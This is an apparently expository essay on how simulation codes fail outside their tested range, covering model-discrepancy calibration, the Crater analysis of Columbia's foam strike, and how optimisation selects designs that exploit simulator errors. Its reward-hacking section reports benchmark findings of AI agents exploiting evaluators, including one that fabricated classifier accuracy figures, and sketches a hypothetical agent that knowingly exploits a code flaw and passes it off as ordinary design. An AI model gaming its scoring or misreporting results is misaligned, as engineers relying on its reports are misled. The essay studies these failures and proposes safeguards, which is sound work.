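The mass starts at rest at $x=4$. The modeller has measurements of its position, taken once a second for eight seconds, for $m=1$ and $m=2$, and must predict the highest speed the mass will reach when $m=5$. So both the value of $m$ and the quantity of interest are new.

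The "measurements" come from a more complicated simulation that the modeller can't see. In that simulation the damper warms as it moves, which changes the damping coefficient $c$, so no single value of $c$ is correct. Oliver and colleagues ask what a modeller could conclude under three states of knowledge.

Suppose the modeller believes the equation is exact. Fitting it to the $m=1$ data gives $k\approx2.95$, close to the true value of 3, and $c\approx0.8$, both with little uncertainty. The fitted model's misses are hard to see on a plot, but the measurement noise is only 0.01. At three of the eight times, a miss that large would have a probability of about one in a million or less if the fitted model were correct. Noise can't explain these misses, and this modeller has no other explanation. The researchers therefore reject the model for extrapolation because nothing indicates how large its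 errors will be at $m=5$, even though they have been small so far.

A modeller who knows that the damper formula is wrong, but not why, can account for the misses by letting $c$ vary at random. The prediction is still unjustified, because the variation might grow or shrink as the mass increases.

Finally, suppose the modeller has noticed the damper getting warm. A heavier mass loses energy more slowly, so it should heat the damper less, and $c$ should vary less. If so, a spread in $c$ wide enough for $m=1$ is more than wide enough for $m=5$. This explanation can also be tested, since fitting the $m=2$ data should require a smaller spread than fitting the $m=1$ data. The best-fitting standard deviation of $c$ does fall, from 0.041 at $m=1$ to 0.023 at $m=2$. Every measurement at both masses is plausible under the model, and the true top speed at $m=5$ lies well within its predicted range.

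The modeller who can't explain the misses and the modeller who noticed the heat use the same equations with the same random spread in $c$. They differ only in that the second has a reason, backed by a test, to expect the errors to shrink. A reviewer who saw only the input files and outputs couldn't tell which prediction was justified. If a research agent proposes a run outside the tested regime, its log therefore needs to include the physical reason for expecting the error to stay small and whatever evidence the agent has for that reason.

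The heat argument also works only for heavier masses. A mass lighter than 1 would warm the damper more, so the spread fitted at $m=1$ might be too narrow. This prediction was easy because, with $k=3$ and $m=5$, raising $c$ from 0.8 to 0.9 changes the top speed by less than 2%. The researchers wrote the hidden simulation themselves, so the example shows what a justification looks like but not how often real projects can find one. They say that for many embedded models nobody has yet worked out which conditions define the safe range.

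### Model discrepancy

Statisticians have a general way to write down a code's error. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, proposed a calibration method that corrects for the mismatch remaining even at the best-fitting constants. In its simplest form, the model behind it is

$$z_i=\eta(x_i,\theta)+\delta(x_i)+e_i.$$

The measurement $z_i$ at condition $x_i$ is the code's output $\eta$, computed with constants $\theta$, plus the model discrepancy $\delta$ and measurement noise $e_i$. Averaging repeated measurements reduces the noise but not the discrepancy.

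Many people calibrate codes as if $\delta$ were zero. O'Hagan (2015), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, shows what then goes wrong, partly with results from a 2014 study with Brynjarsdóttir. One example is a simple machine that turns effort $x$ into work. The code assumes that work is $\beta x$, and the true value of $\beta$ is 0.65. Friction and other losses mean that the real machine produces

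$$\frac{0.65\,x}{1+0.05\,x}.$$

With 11 measurements at efforts between 0.1 and 4, calibration gives $\beta=0.562$ with a standard deviation of 0.029. With 91 measurements, it gives 0.571 with a standard deviation of 0.012. At an effort of 6, the real machine produces 3.0 units of work, but the code predicts 3.37 with the first calibration and 3.43 with the second. The first prediction is about two of its own standard deviations too high, and the second is about six. The extra measurements left the error about as large as before but made the prediction look much more certain.

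Using the true value of $\beta$ would make this prediction worse (3.9 units of work), because the fitted value absorbed some of the friction.

In O'Hagan's other example, an object heats up in a hot medium and then cools as the medium cools. The code has roughly the right shape, but the real cooling follows a different curve. Each calibration used 91 measurements and ignored discrepancy. Standard deviations are in brackets:

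| | Data up to time 1 | Data up to time 2 | Data up to time 4 | True value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Initial heating rate | 10.57 (0.11) | 11.11 (0.13) | 12.77 (0.19) | 10 |
| Peak temperature | 19.42 (1.55) | 14.75 (0.38) | 11.85 (0.08) | 12.17 |
| Time of peak | 5.00 (0.47) | 3.61 (0.13) | 2.52 (0.04) | 2.24 |

The peak comes at time 2.24, so the first two calibrations must extrapolate to reach it, and they miss it badly. The last calibration has data on both sides of the peak and comes much closer, but it has a larger error in the initial heating rate than either of the others. The constants have shifted to make up for the faulty cooling curve. A constant calibrated this way is partly a correction for one range of data, so there is no reason to expect it to be right for another.

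Including $\delta$ helps inside the range of the data. Modelers usually represent $\delta$ with a Gaussian process, a flexible statistical curve that follows the data where there are any and gradually returns to a preset average, normally zero, where there are none. For the simple machine, with data up to an effort of 4, predictions at an effort of 1.5 are good and improve with more data. At 6, more data from the same range doesn't help, and predictions get worse further out. The stated uncertainty grows, but O'Hagan warns that it may still be too small.

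Measurements reveal only the sum of the code's output and the discrepancy. For any value of $\beta$, some curve $\delta$ makes that sum match reality exactly for efforts between 0 and 4. One analyst could choose 0.65 and another 0.5, and with suitable discrepancies both would fit perfectly. Far beyond the data, both discrepancies return to zero, so the predictions come from the codes alone. At an effort of 20, the two codes predict 13 and 10 units of work, while the real machine produces 6.5.

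The discrepancy is the combined effect of whatever physics the code leaves out, and it usually changes with conditions. For the cooling ball, it is small below 80 °C and very large at 800 °C. So a discrepancy learned in one region can't simply be applied to another, the way a kilogram can be subtracted from every reading of a badly zeroed scale.

Knowing more about the discrepancy $\delta$ helps. For the simple machine, O'Hagan suggests requiring $\delta$ to be zero at zero effort and increasingly negative as effort increases, since friction can only take work away. *Physical Parameter Calibration* (2022) notes that the method works well on this example when given such information, but that the numerical conditions it needs are hard to obtain. As with the warm damper, the support for extrapolating comes from knowing why the code is wrong.

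Some newer results are more encouraging. Li and Xiong (2026), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation*, get a unique answer by fixing the discrepancy's average over the range of the data, at zero unless the user has a better value. In one artificial example, their method and an older one both fit the data well, but theirs stayed closer to the truth outside that range. They also report accurate predictions for the mirrors in chip-making machines at temperatures far above those in the data. But the constraint is still an assumption about the physics, and someone has to justify it. It held in the artificial example, where the true discrepancy averaged zero. It fails for the simple machine, where friction makes the discrepancy negative everywhere. With data up to 4, the default would put $\beta$ at about 0.57 instead of 0.65.

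*Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) recommends adding a discrepancy term when the errors left after calibration form a smooth pattern instead of random scatter. An agent could easily check for this warning sign, but not finding it wouldn't prove much, because even for the simple machine, according to O'Hagan, it takes a lot of data to see that the real curve bends.

### Crater and the foam strike on *Columbia*

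On 16 January 2003, 82 seconds after lift-off, a large piece of insulating foam came off the space shuttle *Columbia*'s fuel tank and hit the left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes how engineers estimated the damage, which they had to do while the shuttle was in orbit.

They used Crater, a formula that predicts how deep a piece of debris will penetrate the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. It descends from a 1966 equation for micrometeoroid impacts:

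$$p=\frac{0.0195\,(L/d)^{0.45}\,d\,\rho_P^{0.27}\,(V-V^*)^{2/3}}{S_T^{1/4}\,\rho_T^{1/6}}.$$

Here $p$ is the depth, and $L$, $d$ and $\rho_P$ are the debris's length, diameter and density. $V$ is the debris's speed perpendicular to the tile, and $V^*$ is the speed it needs to break the tile's coating. $S_T$ and $\rho_T$ are the tile's strength and density. The constant 0.0195 and the formula's limits came from tests with small projectiles. Nobody had tested large ones, because nobody believed large debris could hit the shuttle.

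| Condition | Limit | *Columbia* analysis | Within the limit? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length-to-diameter ratio | 1 to 20 | 3.3 | Yes |
| Debris density (lb per cubic foot) | 1 to 3 | 2.4 | Yes |
| Speed (feet per second) | up to 810 | about 700 | Yes |
| Diameter (inches) | 0.4 to 2.0 | 6 | No |
| Volume (cubic inches) | up to 3 | 1,200 | No |

The volume limit comes from the test record, and the others apply to the equation's inputs. The two kinds of limit don't match well. For example, a cylinder 2 inches in diameter with a length-to-diameter ratio of 3.3 meets every input limit, but its volume is about 21 cubic inches, seven times that of the largest test projectile.

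If everything else in the equation stays the same, including the ratio $L/d$, the predicted depth is proportional to the diameter. Increasing the diameter from the 2-inch limit to 6 inches therefore triples the predicted depth, while the volume of the debris grows 27-fold. The formula keeps this proportionality at any size, but all the tests had used single tiles, and a piece of foam 20 inches long could hit several at once.

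The input $V^*$ was also an extrapolation. *Orbiter Assessment of STS-107 ET Bipod Insulation Ramp Impact* (Parker, Chao and colleagues, 2003), a set of Boeing slides for NASA, lists test values that fall from 542 feet per second for the smallest projectiles to 208 for those of 3 cubic inches. The Boeing team used 33 for the foam, whose volume they estimated at up to 1,920 cubic inches. With foam moving at 720 feet per second and hitting at 10 degrees, $V$ is about 125 feet per second, and the slides give a depth of 3.37 inches. (The rounded inputs on the slides give about 3.2.) Doubling $V^*$ reduces the depth to 2.49 inches. The tiles in the places they considered were 1.7 to 3.1 inches thick, so the choice of $V^*$ could determine whether the calculation predicted that the foam would go right through.

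The engineer who ran Crater had formal training and Boeing's certification, but had used the program only twice before and had reservations about using it for this foam. Boeing had just moved responsibility for Crater from California to Houston, and the engineer didn't consult the more experienced people in California.

In six of the nine cases on the slides, Crater predicted damage deeper than the full thickness of the tile. At one location the predicted depth was 4.7 inches, in a tile less than 3 inches thick. If these depths were right, the foam had exposed the aluminium underneath, which could burn through on re-entry.

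The team discounted the result for two reasons. First, the formula leaves out a denser, stronger layer at the bottom of each tile. This was a fair physical point, but nobody had tested whether that layer would stop a piece of foam this large. Second, Crater had predicted more damage than occurred in the tests, so engineers considered it conservative.

That second reason extrapolates the discrepancy $\delta$. The tests had shown that $\delta$ was negative for projectiles of up to 3 cubic inches, and the team assumed it was still negative for one at least 400 times larger. This projectile was too far outside the tests for them to trust Crater's prediction, but they still trusted its bias, which came from the same tests.

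The slides do contain one comparison with foam of about the right size. On an earlier flight, STS-50, a piece that size was missing from the tank, and inspectors later found a half-inch-deep gouge in a tile. For the estimated conditions of that impact, Crater's formula gives 0.53 inches, barely more than the measured depth. This was weak evidence too, since the analysts had to estimate the angle, and another two degrees would have raised the calculated depth to 1.60 inches. But it did not support the idea that Crater was conservative for large pieces of foam.

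### From ice to foam on the wing's leading edge

The team separately assessed the front edge of the wing, which was made of reinforced carbon-carbon, a hard, heat-resistant composite. They used an algorithm similar to Crater. Engineers had calibrated this algorithm in 1984 by firing ice projectiles, 0.875 inches across and 3.75 inches long, at reinforced carbon-carbon. According to Parker and colleagues, there were no test data for foam hitting this material.

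The algorithm predicted damage 0.23 inches deep at an impact angle of 15 degrees, almost exactly the panel's thickness of 0.233 inches. At 20 degrees it predicted 0.28 inches. One possible path had the foam hitting the leading edge at 21 degrees, so here too the calculation implied a hole.

The analysts reasoned that foam is softer and less dense than ice, and concluded that an impact at 21 degrees would not penetrate. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board calls this a qualitative extrapolation, and reports that some engineers were uncomfortable with it but nobody analyzed the leading edge further. The comparison with ice left out the difference in size. Assuming the density of solid ice, one of the 1984 projectiles weighed about 0.07 pounds, while a 1,200-cubic-inch block of the foam weighed about 1.7 pounds, more than twenty times as much.

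The foam had in fact broken the leading edge. During re-entry on 1 February, hot gas entered the wing and *Columbia* broke up, killing all seven people aboard.

### What a range check would have caught

An automatic range check requires no experience with Crater, and it would have flagged the diameter as soon as the engineer typed it in. With a volume limit, it would also have caught debris like the 21-cubic-inch cylinder. For the leading edge, it could have reported that the calibration data were for ice and the debris was foam.

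However, the team already knew that Crater was outside its tests. Parker and colleagues compare a volume of 1,920 cubic inches with 3 cubic inches in the tests, in the last line of a slide headed "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration". A software warning would have given them no new information, and they could have answered it with the same argument about conservatism.

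The check would have made a difference only if it had covered that argument as well. The finding that Crater overpredicts came from tests on projectiles of up to 3 cubic inches, so it was validated only in that range. If the records had listed this limit with the bias, a check could have flagged the correction as well as the prediction. The team would then have had to treat the depth of the damage as unknown, because no tests supported adjusting the prediction in either direction.

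The engineers could not have learned how deep the damage was from a range check. More detailed structural codes could handle larger debris, but Boeing and NASA had not approved them for this use because comparing their results with tests would have taken too long. Checking Crater also could not establish where the foam had hit, and Crater covered only the tiles. Engineers asked for images of the wing in orbit, which might have helped, but NASA's managers declined to get them.

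People can also misuse a flag by treating "outside the tested regime" as permission to ignore the result. Both calculations were out of range and predicted serious damage, and each time the team found a reason to expect less. Taking the predictions at face value would have been poor science, but it would have led to more caution. When an unsupported prediction is alarming and the possible harm is severe, it is sensible to look for evidence that doesn't depend on the code. Investigators did this after the accident by firing a block of foam at a leading-edge panel, and the foam knocked a large hole in it.

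## How optimisation seeks out a simulator's errors

The accident set the foam size and other conditions that engineers modelled with Crater, and the code could have erred in either direction under those conditions. An agent searching for the best design picks its own conditions based on the code's output. If the code is too optimistic about some group of designs, those designs get high scores and the agent keeps them. Running one case outside the code's tested range is already a risk, and an agent that runs thousands and keeps the best will probably end up where the code is most optimistic.

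### Reward hacking, with and without intent

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that the scoring rule allows but its designer did not intend. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) uses the term for agents exploiting weaknesses in how their work is evaluated. When a simulation code computes the score, any error in the code can be such a weakness.

Agents can come to rely on such an error in different ways. Suppose an engineer asks for the cheapest sodium loop that stays below 550 °C. A careful agent proposes a flow rate lower than any in the tests, says so in its report, and gives a physical reason for expecting the code's error to stay small. This is honest extrapolation, and although the answer may be wrong, the engineer knows what to check.

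A careless agent simulates 10,000 loop designs and submits the cheapest one that passes. That design is cheap partly because the code overestimates heat transfer at its flow rate. The agent never looked at the heat-transfer formula and doesn't know it is wrong. By sorting the designs by score, it unintentionally selected one that benefits from the error.

A dishonest agent reads the source code and notices that the calculated heat transfer jumps where the code switches formulas. It knowingly exploits this by placing the loop just past the jump, then reports the result as an ordinary design.

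The careless agent and the dishonest one could submit identical input files, so the engineer would have to read their logs to tell them apart, and logs can be ambiguous. Thaman tested 13 models on multi-step jobs such as searching server logs and building data pipelines. In 72% of the episodes with an exploit, the model's written reasoning included an explicit rationale. One model made up accuracy figures for a classifier it hadn't trained, and described this as "prioritizing producing a valid submission given time constraints".

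Exploit rates in that benchmark ranged from 0% to 13.9%, depending on the model. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gave newer models longer engineering tasks and found exploit attempts in 38 of 2,912 trials, or 1.3%. Neither benchmark was designed to measure how often agents exploit errors in a physics code, but the rates suggest that knowing exploitation is fairly rare. Any search that uses an imperfect score can still select results that benefit from the score's errors, even if the agent doesn't intend to exploit them.

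### Why the winner looks too good

Write the code's score for design $i$ as

$$s_i = v_i + e_i,$$

where $v_i$ is the design's true value and $e_i$ is the code's error. Suppose an agent scores 10,000 designs that are all equally good, and the errors are independent and follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The score of a design picked at random is right on average. But the largest of 10,000 such errors averages 3.85, so the winner looks about 3.9 better than it is. The overstatement grows slowly with the size of the search:

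| Designs scored | How much better the winner looks than it is, on average |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 |

Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The optimizer's curse* that people who choose the option with the best estimate should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is unbiased. The example of three designs is theirs, and the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes it.

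Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, apply the same idea to robots that learn in simulators, and call the overstatement "simulation optimization bias". A short argument shows why it can't be negative. Let $*$ mark the design that is truly best. The winner's score is always at least as high as that design's score, so

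$$E\big[\max_i s_i\big] \;\ge\; E[s_*] \;=\; v_* \;=\; \max_i v_i.$$

On average, then, the winning score is at least as high as the value of the best design that exists.

Now suppose that 100 of the 10,000 designs lie outside the code's tested regime, where the error has a standard deviation of 10. The top-scoring design among those 100 looks about 25 better than it is, while the top-scoring design among the other 9,900 still looks about 3.9 better. The chance that the top-scoring design overall comes from inside the tested regime is less than one in a million billion.

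Even with only ten untested designs instead of 100, the optimiser would pick one of them about 99% of the time. With only one, it would pick that design about 35% of the time, whereas a person choosing at random would pick it once in 10,000 tries.

Equally good designs are an extreme case. Smith and Winkler (2007), in their *Correction to* that paper, confirm that the disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move further apart. If the true values also have a standard deviation of 1 and every design is inside the tested regime, the winner scores about 5.4 above average, and half of that, 2.7, is real improvement. But if 100 of the designs are outside the tested regime, the winner scores about 25 and is really only 0.25 better than average, less than a tenth of the improvement found when every design was inside it.

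Errors in real codes aren't independent either. Neighbouring designs tend to share them, so 10,000 similar designs may behave like a few hundred separate ones, which would lower the 3.9 to about 3. However, agents usually try variations on designs that scored well rather than sampling at random, and this leads them towards the largest errors.

Cole and colleagues measured something similar in current agents by scoring each agent's finished work on cases the agent had been able to test against, and again on hidden cases. On a 100-point scale, the visible scores averaged 18 points higher. Even so, choosing the attempt with the best visible score out of eight gave a hidden score 6.4 points higher than choosing at random, about half the gain from a perfect choice. The benefit was smaller on tasks where visible scores exceeded hidden scores by more. On one task, detecting bearing faults on new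 machines, every attempt got a perfect visible score, so the visible scores were no help in choosing between them.

### Google's solar panels

The most detailed account of a language model exploiting errors in a physics code comes from Google. In *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search*, Brenner, Dorfman and Platt (2026) looked for arrangements of solar cells that collect more energy than a flat panel on the same patch of roof. A flat panel wastes much of the morning and evening light, which hits it at a shallow angle.

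They used a code from a 2012 study by Bernardi and colleagues. The code follows the sun over Boston on 21 June 2011 in six-minute steps. It divides each panel into small cells and traces a line from each cell's centre to the sun. If the line hits another panel, the cell is in shade. Otherwise, the code calculates how much light gets through the panel's transparent cover, follows the reflected light for one bounce, and adds up the energy over the day.

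Google's coding agent, Antigravity, started from a PDF of the 2012 paper. It found the code online, got its outdated dependencies working, and reproduced the published results for a flat panel and for an open cube, the best of the human designs. It also found several small errors in the code, such as the wrong refractive index for light on its second bounce. The researchers fixed them before starting the search.

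The search program, ERA, gives a language model a short program that generates a structure, along with the structure's score, and has it write a modified version. It repeats this many times, building a tree of candidates. ERA soon found structures that scored about four times as high as the flat panel. They had panels floating about ten metres up with no support, so light could pass underneath.

The optics code accepted the unsupported panels because it had no rule requiring supports. But the missing supports can't account for the whole score of four. By the study's sunlight formula, the direct light entering a 20-metre cube over that day is only about 2.2 times the light falling on the cube's base. The flat panel reflects about 15% of its light, so even a perfect absorber filling the cube would collect only about 2.5 times as much energy as the flat panel. Some panels may have been outside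 the permitted box, a problem Brenner and colleagues also report, or the code may have counted some light twice.

Antigravity proposed a fix for the floating panels. A new routine starts from the triangles that touch the ground and moves outward through shared corners. If it can't reach every triangle, the structure gets a large penalty.

When the researchers restarted the search, ERA again found very high scores, this time with stacks of overlapping panels and slivers less than a millimetre across. With gaps this small, the code's arithmetic failed to detect that a panel was in the way. Light passed through solid material, and several panels could collect the same light. The researchers added penalties for overlap and repeated the cycle of searching, examining the top-scoring designs, patching the code or the scoring rule, and restarting. Antigravity examined the designs together with a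 human expert.

The floating panels scored well mostly because the scoring rule was missing a requirement. The slivers scored well because of a numerical error, at a panel size far from the shapes in the 2012 study. Brenner and colleagues write that the optimiser "discovered" how to exploit this error, but their evidence includes only designs and scores, not the language model's reasoning. The slivers could therefore have emerged because high-scoring designs were selected, without the model intending to exploit the error.

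After the repairs, the best designs scored as follows:

| Design | Limit on panel area, relative to the flat panel | Daily energy, relative to the flat panel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High Table | 3 times | 1.99 |
| Open cube (human design) | 5 times | 2.24 |
| Cavity Fin | 5 times | 2.30 |
| Tilted Waffle | 20 times | 2.29 |

The High Table, which has two walls and a roof, looks useful because it collects 89% of the open cube's energy with 40% less material. The Cavity Fin beats the open cube by 2.9%. Anyone would question a score four times the flat panel's, but an undiscovered exploit that added 3% would look exactly like a small, genuine improvement. The study includes no measurements of a built structure, and its final scores come from a patched version of the same code. Each patch also makes the code slightly different from the one Bernardi and colleagues used, so earlier tests may no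 longer apply to it.

### Earlier cases

Researchers who use computers to evolve designs have known for decades that optimisation can exploit a simulator's errors. Their programs make random changes to a population of designs, keep the high scorers and repeat. Such a program doesn't understand physics or intend anything, so its exploitation of errors shows that selection alone can find them. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects 32 anecdotes from this field.

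In the 1990s, Karl Sims bred simulated creatures that could swim. The simulator used the Euler method from the cooling-ball example, which worked well for ordinary motion. Some creatures twitched small body parts so quickly that integration errors added energy and drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds. In later work by Cheney and colleagues, the simulator's time step depended on the number of cells in a creature. Tiny creatures got a long time step and sank into the ground between steps, and the force the simulator applied to push them out also moved them along.

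In 1997, Feldt evolved control software for the cable that brings an aircraft to a stop when it lands on a carrier. Near-perfect solutions appeared almost at once. They created a force so large that the number no longer fitted in the computer's memory and rolled over to zero, which counted as an extremely gentle landing under the scoring rule.

Another group searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using a model of the forces between atoms that *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes as "well-vetted". The search put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists patched the model, but the next search produced a result that broke a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration. The vetting had presumably covered arrangements that carbon actually forms.

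*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gathers 26 newer cases from across machine learning. In one, researchers at OpenAI trained agents to play hide-and-seek in the physics simulator MuJoCo. The hiders learned to push a ramp into the corner at an angle that sent it through the wall, so the seekers couldn't use it. The seekers learned to stand on a box and "surf" it to the hiders' shelter, which was possible because the simulator let agents apply a force to themselves without touching the ground.

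In another case, researchers at DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center trained a controller in a simulator of a tokamak, a machine that holds hot plasma in a magnetic field. When they ran the controller on the real machine, the plasma stayed stable, as the simulator had predicted. But the controller was using coils meant for a different purpose, which put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine. This strain could have damaged the machine, and nobody had included it in the score. The physicists asked the team not to use that strategy again, so the team retrained the controller without those coils.

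### Would this happen with an approved code?

A reactor safety engineer could fairly object that these examples involved research codes, games and toy physics. None of the sources used here describes an optimiser exploiting a code that a regulator had formally approved. It may still have happened, and companies may have little reason to publish such cases.

Approved codes are probably better protected against some of these exploits. In a code with as many users as RELAP5, a force that rolls over to zero would probably have been found by now. But long use only shows that a code works on the sensible inputs people choose, and a search can easily try others. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes a search that found an unknown bug in the Atari game Q\*bert, which people had played for decades. Exploiting the bug raised the record score from about 24,000 to nearly a million.

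The selection effect can also occur when every line of the program is correct. The calculations above assume only that the code's errors vary from design to design and that the agent chooses by score. A closure model's errors vary in this way outside its fitted range.

A deliberately pessimistic code gives approved analyses some further protection. If its scores are 5 too low on average, the overstatement of 3.9 inside the tested regime does no harm. But that margin doesn't cover an overstatement of 25 outside it, and the pessimism, like Crater's, may not hold in untested conditions.

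The risk of exploiting simulator errors also depends heavily on how much freedom the agent has. An agent that can change only a pump speed between two tested values has little to exploit, but years of ordinary use give much weaker protection when it can change the geometry, materials and solver settings.

### Penalising uncertain designs

The simplest remedy is to stop optimising the raw score. If the engineers know the standard deviation $\sigma_i$ of the code's error for each design, and the true values have a standard deviation of $\tau$ around zero, the best estimate of a design's true value is

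$$\hat v_i = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma_i^2}\,s_i.$$

With $\tau=1$, this halves the scores inside the tested regime and divides those outside it by 101. In the earlier example, the best tested design's score drops from 5.4 to 2.7, which is its true value on average. The best untested design's score drops from 25 to 0.25, so the agent chooses the tested one.

A more common approach is a conservative objective, which subtracts a penalty for uncertainty:

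$$s_i - \lambda\sigma_i.$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how cautious the search is. The next table uses the same 10,000 designs, with 100 outside the tested regime. The middle column is for the case where all the designs are equally good. The last column is for the case where one untested design is truly 15 better than all the others, and gives that design's chance of beating the best tested one.

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Chance that an untested design wins when all are equal | Chance that the real discovery beats the best tested design |
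| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | nearly 100% | 87% |
| 2 | 77% | 25% |
| 3 | 10% | 6% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 0.6% |

With this many designs, a penalty of two standard deviations usually fails. A penalty of three mostly works, but it misses the discovery 94% of the time. No choice of $\lambda$ avoids this trade-off, because without a measurement the agent can't tell a real gain of 15 from an error of 15 in a design's favour. An agent could therefore use the penalised score to choose what it recommends, and list the untested designs with high raw scores as candidates for an experiment.

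Both formulas also require someone to know $\sigma_i$ where there are no tests. Suppose the engineers estimate the error outside the tested regime as 3, when it is really 10. With $\lambda=3$, the penalty takes only 9 off a score of about 25, and an untested design ranks first again. More generally, the search will move towards the designs whose error is most underestimated.

Distance from the nearest test can serve as a proxy for $\sigma_i$, with a larger penalty for designs further away. It is easy to compute, but the pipe-friction example showed that distance is a poor guide to error, so the penalty would exclude good designs without reliably excluding bad ones. An agent that optimises over a surrogate has the same problem, plus the surrogate's own errors.

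### Keeping the search out of known trouble

When experts know where a simulator is inaccurate, they can keep the search away from those regions. Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) did this in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*. If the controller entered a region where they knew the simulator represented the plasma badly, it lost reward or the training run ended with a large penalty. They call this "learned-region avoidance". They also varied the plasma's pressure, current profile and electrical resistance from run to run, within ranges taken from experiments.

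The controllers then worked on the real machine without further training. In the basic test, the plasma current was off by 0.62 kiloamperes on average, against an error target of 5, and the plasma's edge was off by 0.75 centimetres, against an error target of 2. This is good evidence that a penalised objective can work outside a simulator. But the researchers could penalise only the regions where they knew the simulator was weak, and they missed the strain on the coils until the physicists saw it happen.

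Hard limits can also rule out solutions that work. Dharna and colleagues describe a standard task in which a simulated humanoid learns to walk. The simulator ends the run if the robot's torso drops too low, because simulating a fallen robot normally wastes computer time. When Batra and colleagues removed this limit, the robot fell over at once and learned to glide along on its hips, with its feet hardly touching the ground. The limit had prevented the robot from learning any movements of this kind, though they might not work on a physical robot.

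### Robust optimisation

An agent can score each design on many versions of a simulator, each with different constants, rather than on just one. Robust optimisation looks for a design that does well across these versions, either on average or in the worst case. Muratore and colleagues trained controllers this way for two laboratory devices that balance a ball on a plate and a pole on a cart. Their algorithm estimates an upper bound on how far the controller falls short of the best possible one, and keeps training on more versions until that bound is small enough. The controllers worked on the real devices without any training on them.

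Averaging helps because independent errors partly cancel. With 25 versions, an error of 10 shrinks to 2, and the best of 100 untested designs looks about 5 too good instead of 25. But every version omits the same physics, and averaging can't remove the error this causes. If the error of 10 combines an independent part of 6 with a shared part of 8 (the squares add up to 100), averaging over 25 versions only reduces it to about 8.1, and the best design still looks about 20 too good. For the cooling ball at 800 °C, an agent could try a hundred values of $k$ near 0.02 and none would add the missing radiation.

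The method also gives up some performance, because a design that tolerates every plausible version of a simulator will usually be worse than one tailored to the true version. In an example from Muratore and colleagues, someone strapped into a catapult on either Mars or Venus wants to fly as low as possible, but must set the spring without knowing which planet it is. On either planet, the right setting would keep them on the ground, but the best compromise sends them into the air on both.

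Real tests can show where caution is needed. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021) describes a method that runs some of the controllers found in simulation on the real robot and fits a model of how well other controllers would transfer. The search then balances simulated performance against predicted transfer. The same review describes a simpler check, which correlates simulated scores with real ones. A correlation near 1 suggests the simulator is a good guide, and one near 0 suggests the agent has been exploiting it. Both approaches require real experiments, which people often use simulation to avoid.

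Rejecting any score that seems impossible would take less effort and would have worked for the floating solar panels, but it would also have rejected a correct result that Dharna and colleagues report from quantum optics. In 2014, Mario Krenn wrote a program that searched for arrangements of laboratory equipment producing complex forms of entanglement, a link between particles that classical physics can't explain. Krenn was sure that the equipment the program could use would produce at most nine dimensions of entanglement, but a week later the program had found an arrangement that produced ten.

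Krenn and his PhD supervisor, Anton Zeilinger, spent days working out how the arrangement could do this. The program had rediscovered a technique from the early 1990s, unknown to Krenn, in which nobody can tell which of two crystals produced the photons. Nobody had connected it with entanglement before. The finding led to a new way of describing such experiments with graphs, and several groups have since confirmed some of its predictions in the laboratory. Krenn would have missed the discovery if he had discarded every result above nine.

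## Surrogates trained on a simulation code

The searches described so far mostly ran the simulation code for every design they scored. If each run takes half an hour, scoring 10,000 designs one after another takes about seven months. Agents therefore often train a surrogate, a fast statistical model fitted to the code's outputs, and use it to score designs instead. At 10 milliseconds per design, the same search takes less than two minutes.

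*Machine Learning Visualization Tool for Exploring Parameterized Hydrodynamics* (Jekel, Sterbentz et al., 2024) describes how Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory builds surrogates for MARBL, its code for materials under violent shock. An engineer describes a design with a few numbers, such as layer thicknesses, and sets a range for each. A program picks a few thousand combinations by Latin hypercube sampling, which cuts each range into equal slices and draws one value from every slice. MARBL runs each combination, and a neural network is trained to reproduce the outputs from the inputs, without being given the conservation equations.

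For designs not in its training data, the network's pictures look almost identical to MARBL's. The main exception is turbulent mixing, where the network blurs fine structure into a smooth average. That blurring may be acceptable for estimating the length of a jet, but not for estimating how thoroughly two fluids have mixed.

Agents also build surrogates on their own initiative. *URSA* (2025) describes an agent that built surrogates while designing a fusion capsule with a code called Helios. In *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* (2026), an agent without a ready-made surrogate wrote its own, along with the optimisation loop around it. So even if an engineer gives an agent only a simulation code, some of the agent's results may come from a surrogate.

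A surrogate needs enough simulation runs to learn from. The agent in *AI agents can redesign engineering parts* (2026) had about 1,650 parameters to adjust and only fifteen simulations. That was far too few to train a surrogate, so the agent read the full results of every run instead.

### Two nested limits

As before, let $\eta(x)$ be the code's output and $\delta(x)$ the model discrepancy, so that reality is $\eta+\delta$. Let $\epsilon(x)$ be the surrogate's error relative to the code, so that the surrogate's output is $\eta+\epsilon$. Then

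$$\text{surrogate} - \text{reality} = \epsilon(x) - \delta(x).$$

*Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025) draws the same distinction between surrogate error and model discrepancy. Comparing a surrogate with its code measures only $\epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ is zero everywhere, the surrogate reproduces all the code's mistakes, so this comparison can't show whether either one matches reality.

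A surrogate therefore has two limits, one nested inside the other. Its training range is where $\epsilon$ should be small, and the code's tested regime is where measurements show that $\delta$ is acceptable. The cooling-ball code can illustrate all four combinations. Suppose someone runs it for starting temperatures $T_0$ from 30 to 1,000 °C and durations $t$ of up to 30 minutes, and fits the surrogate

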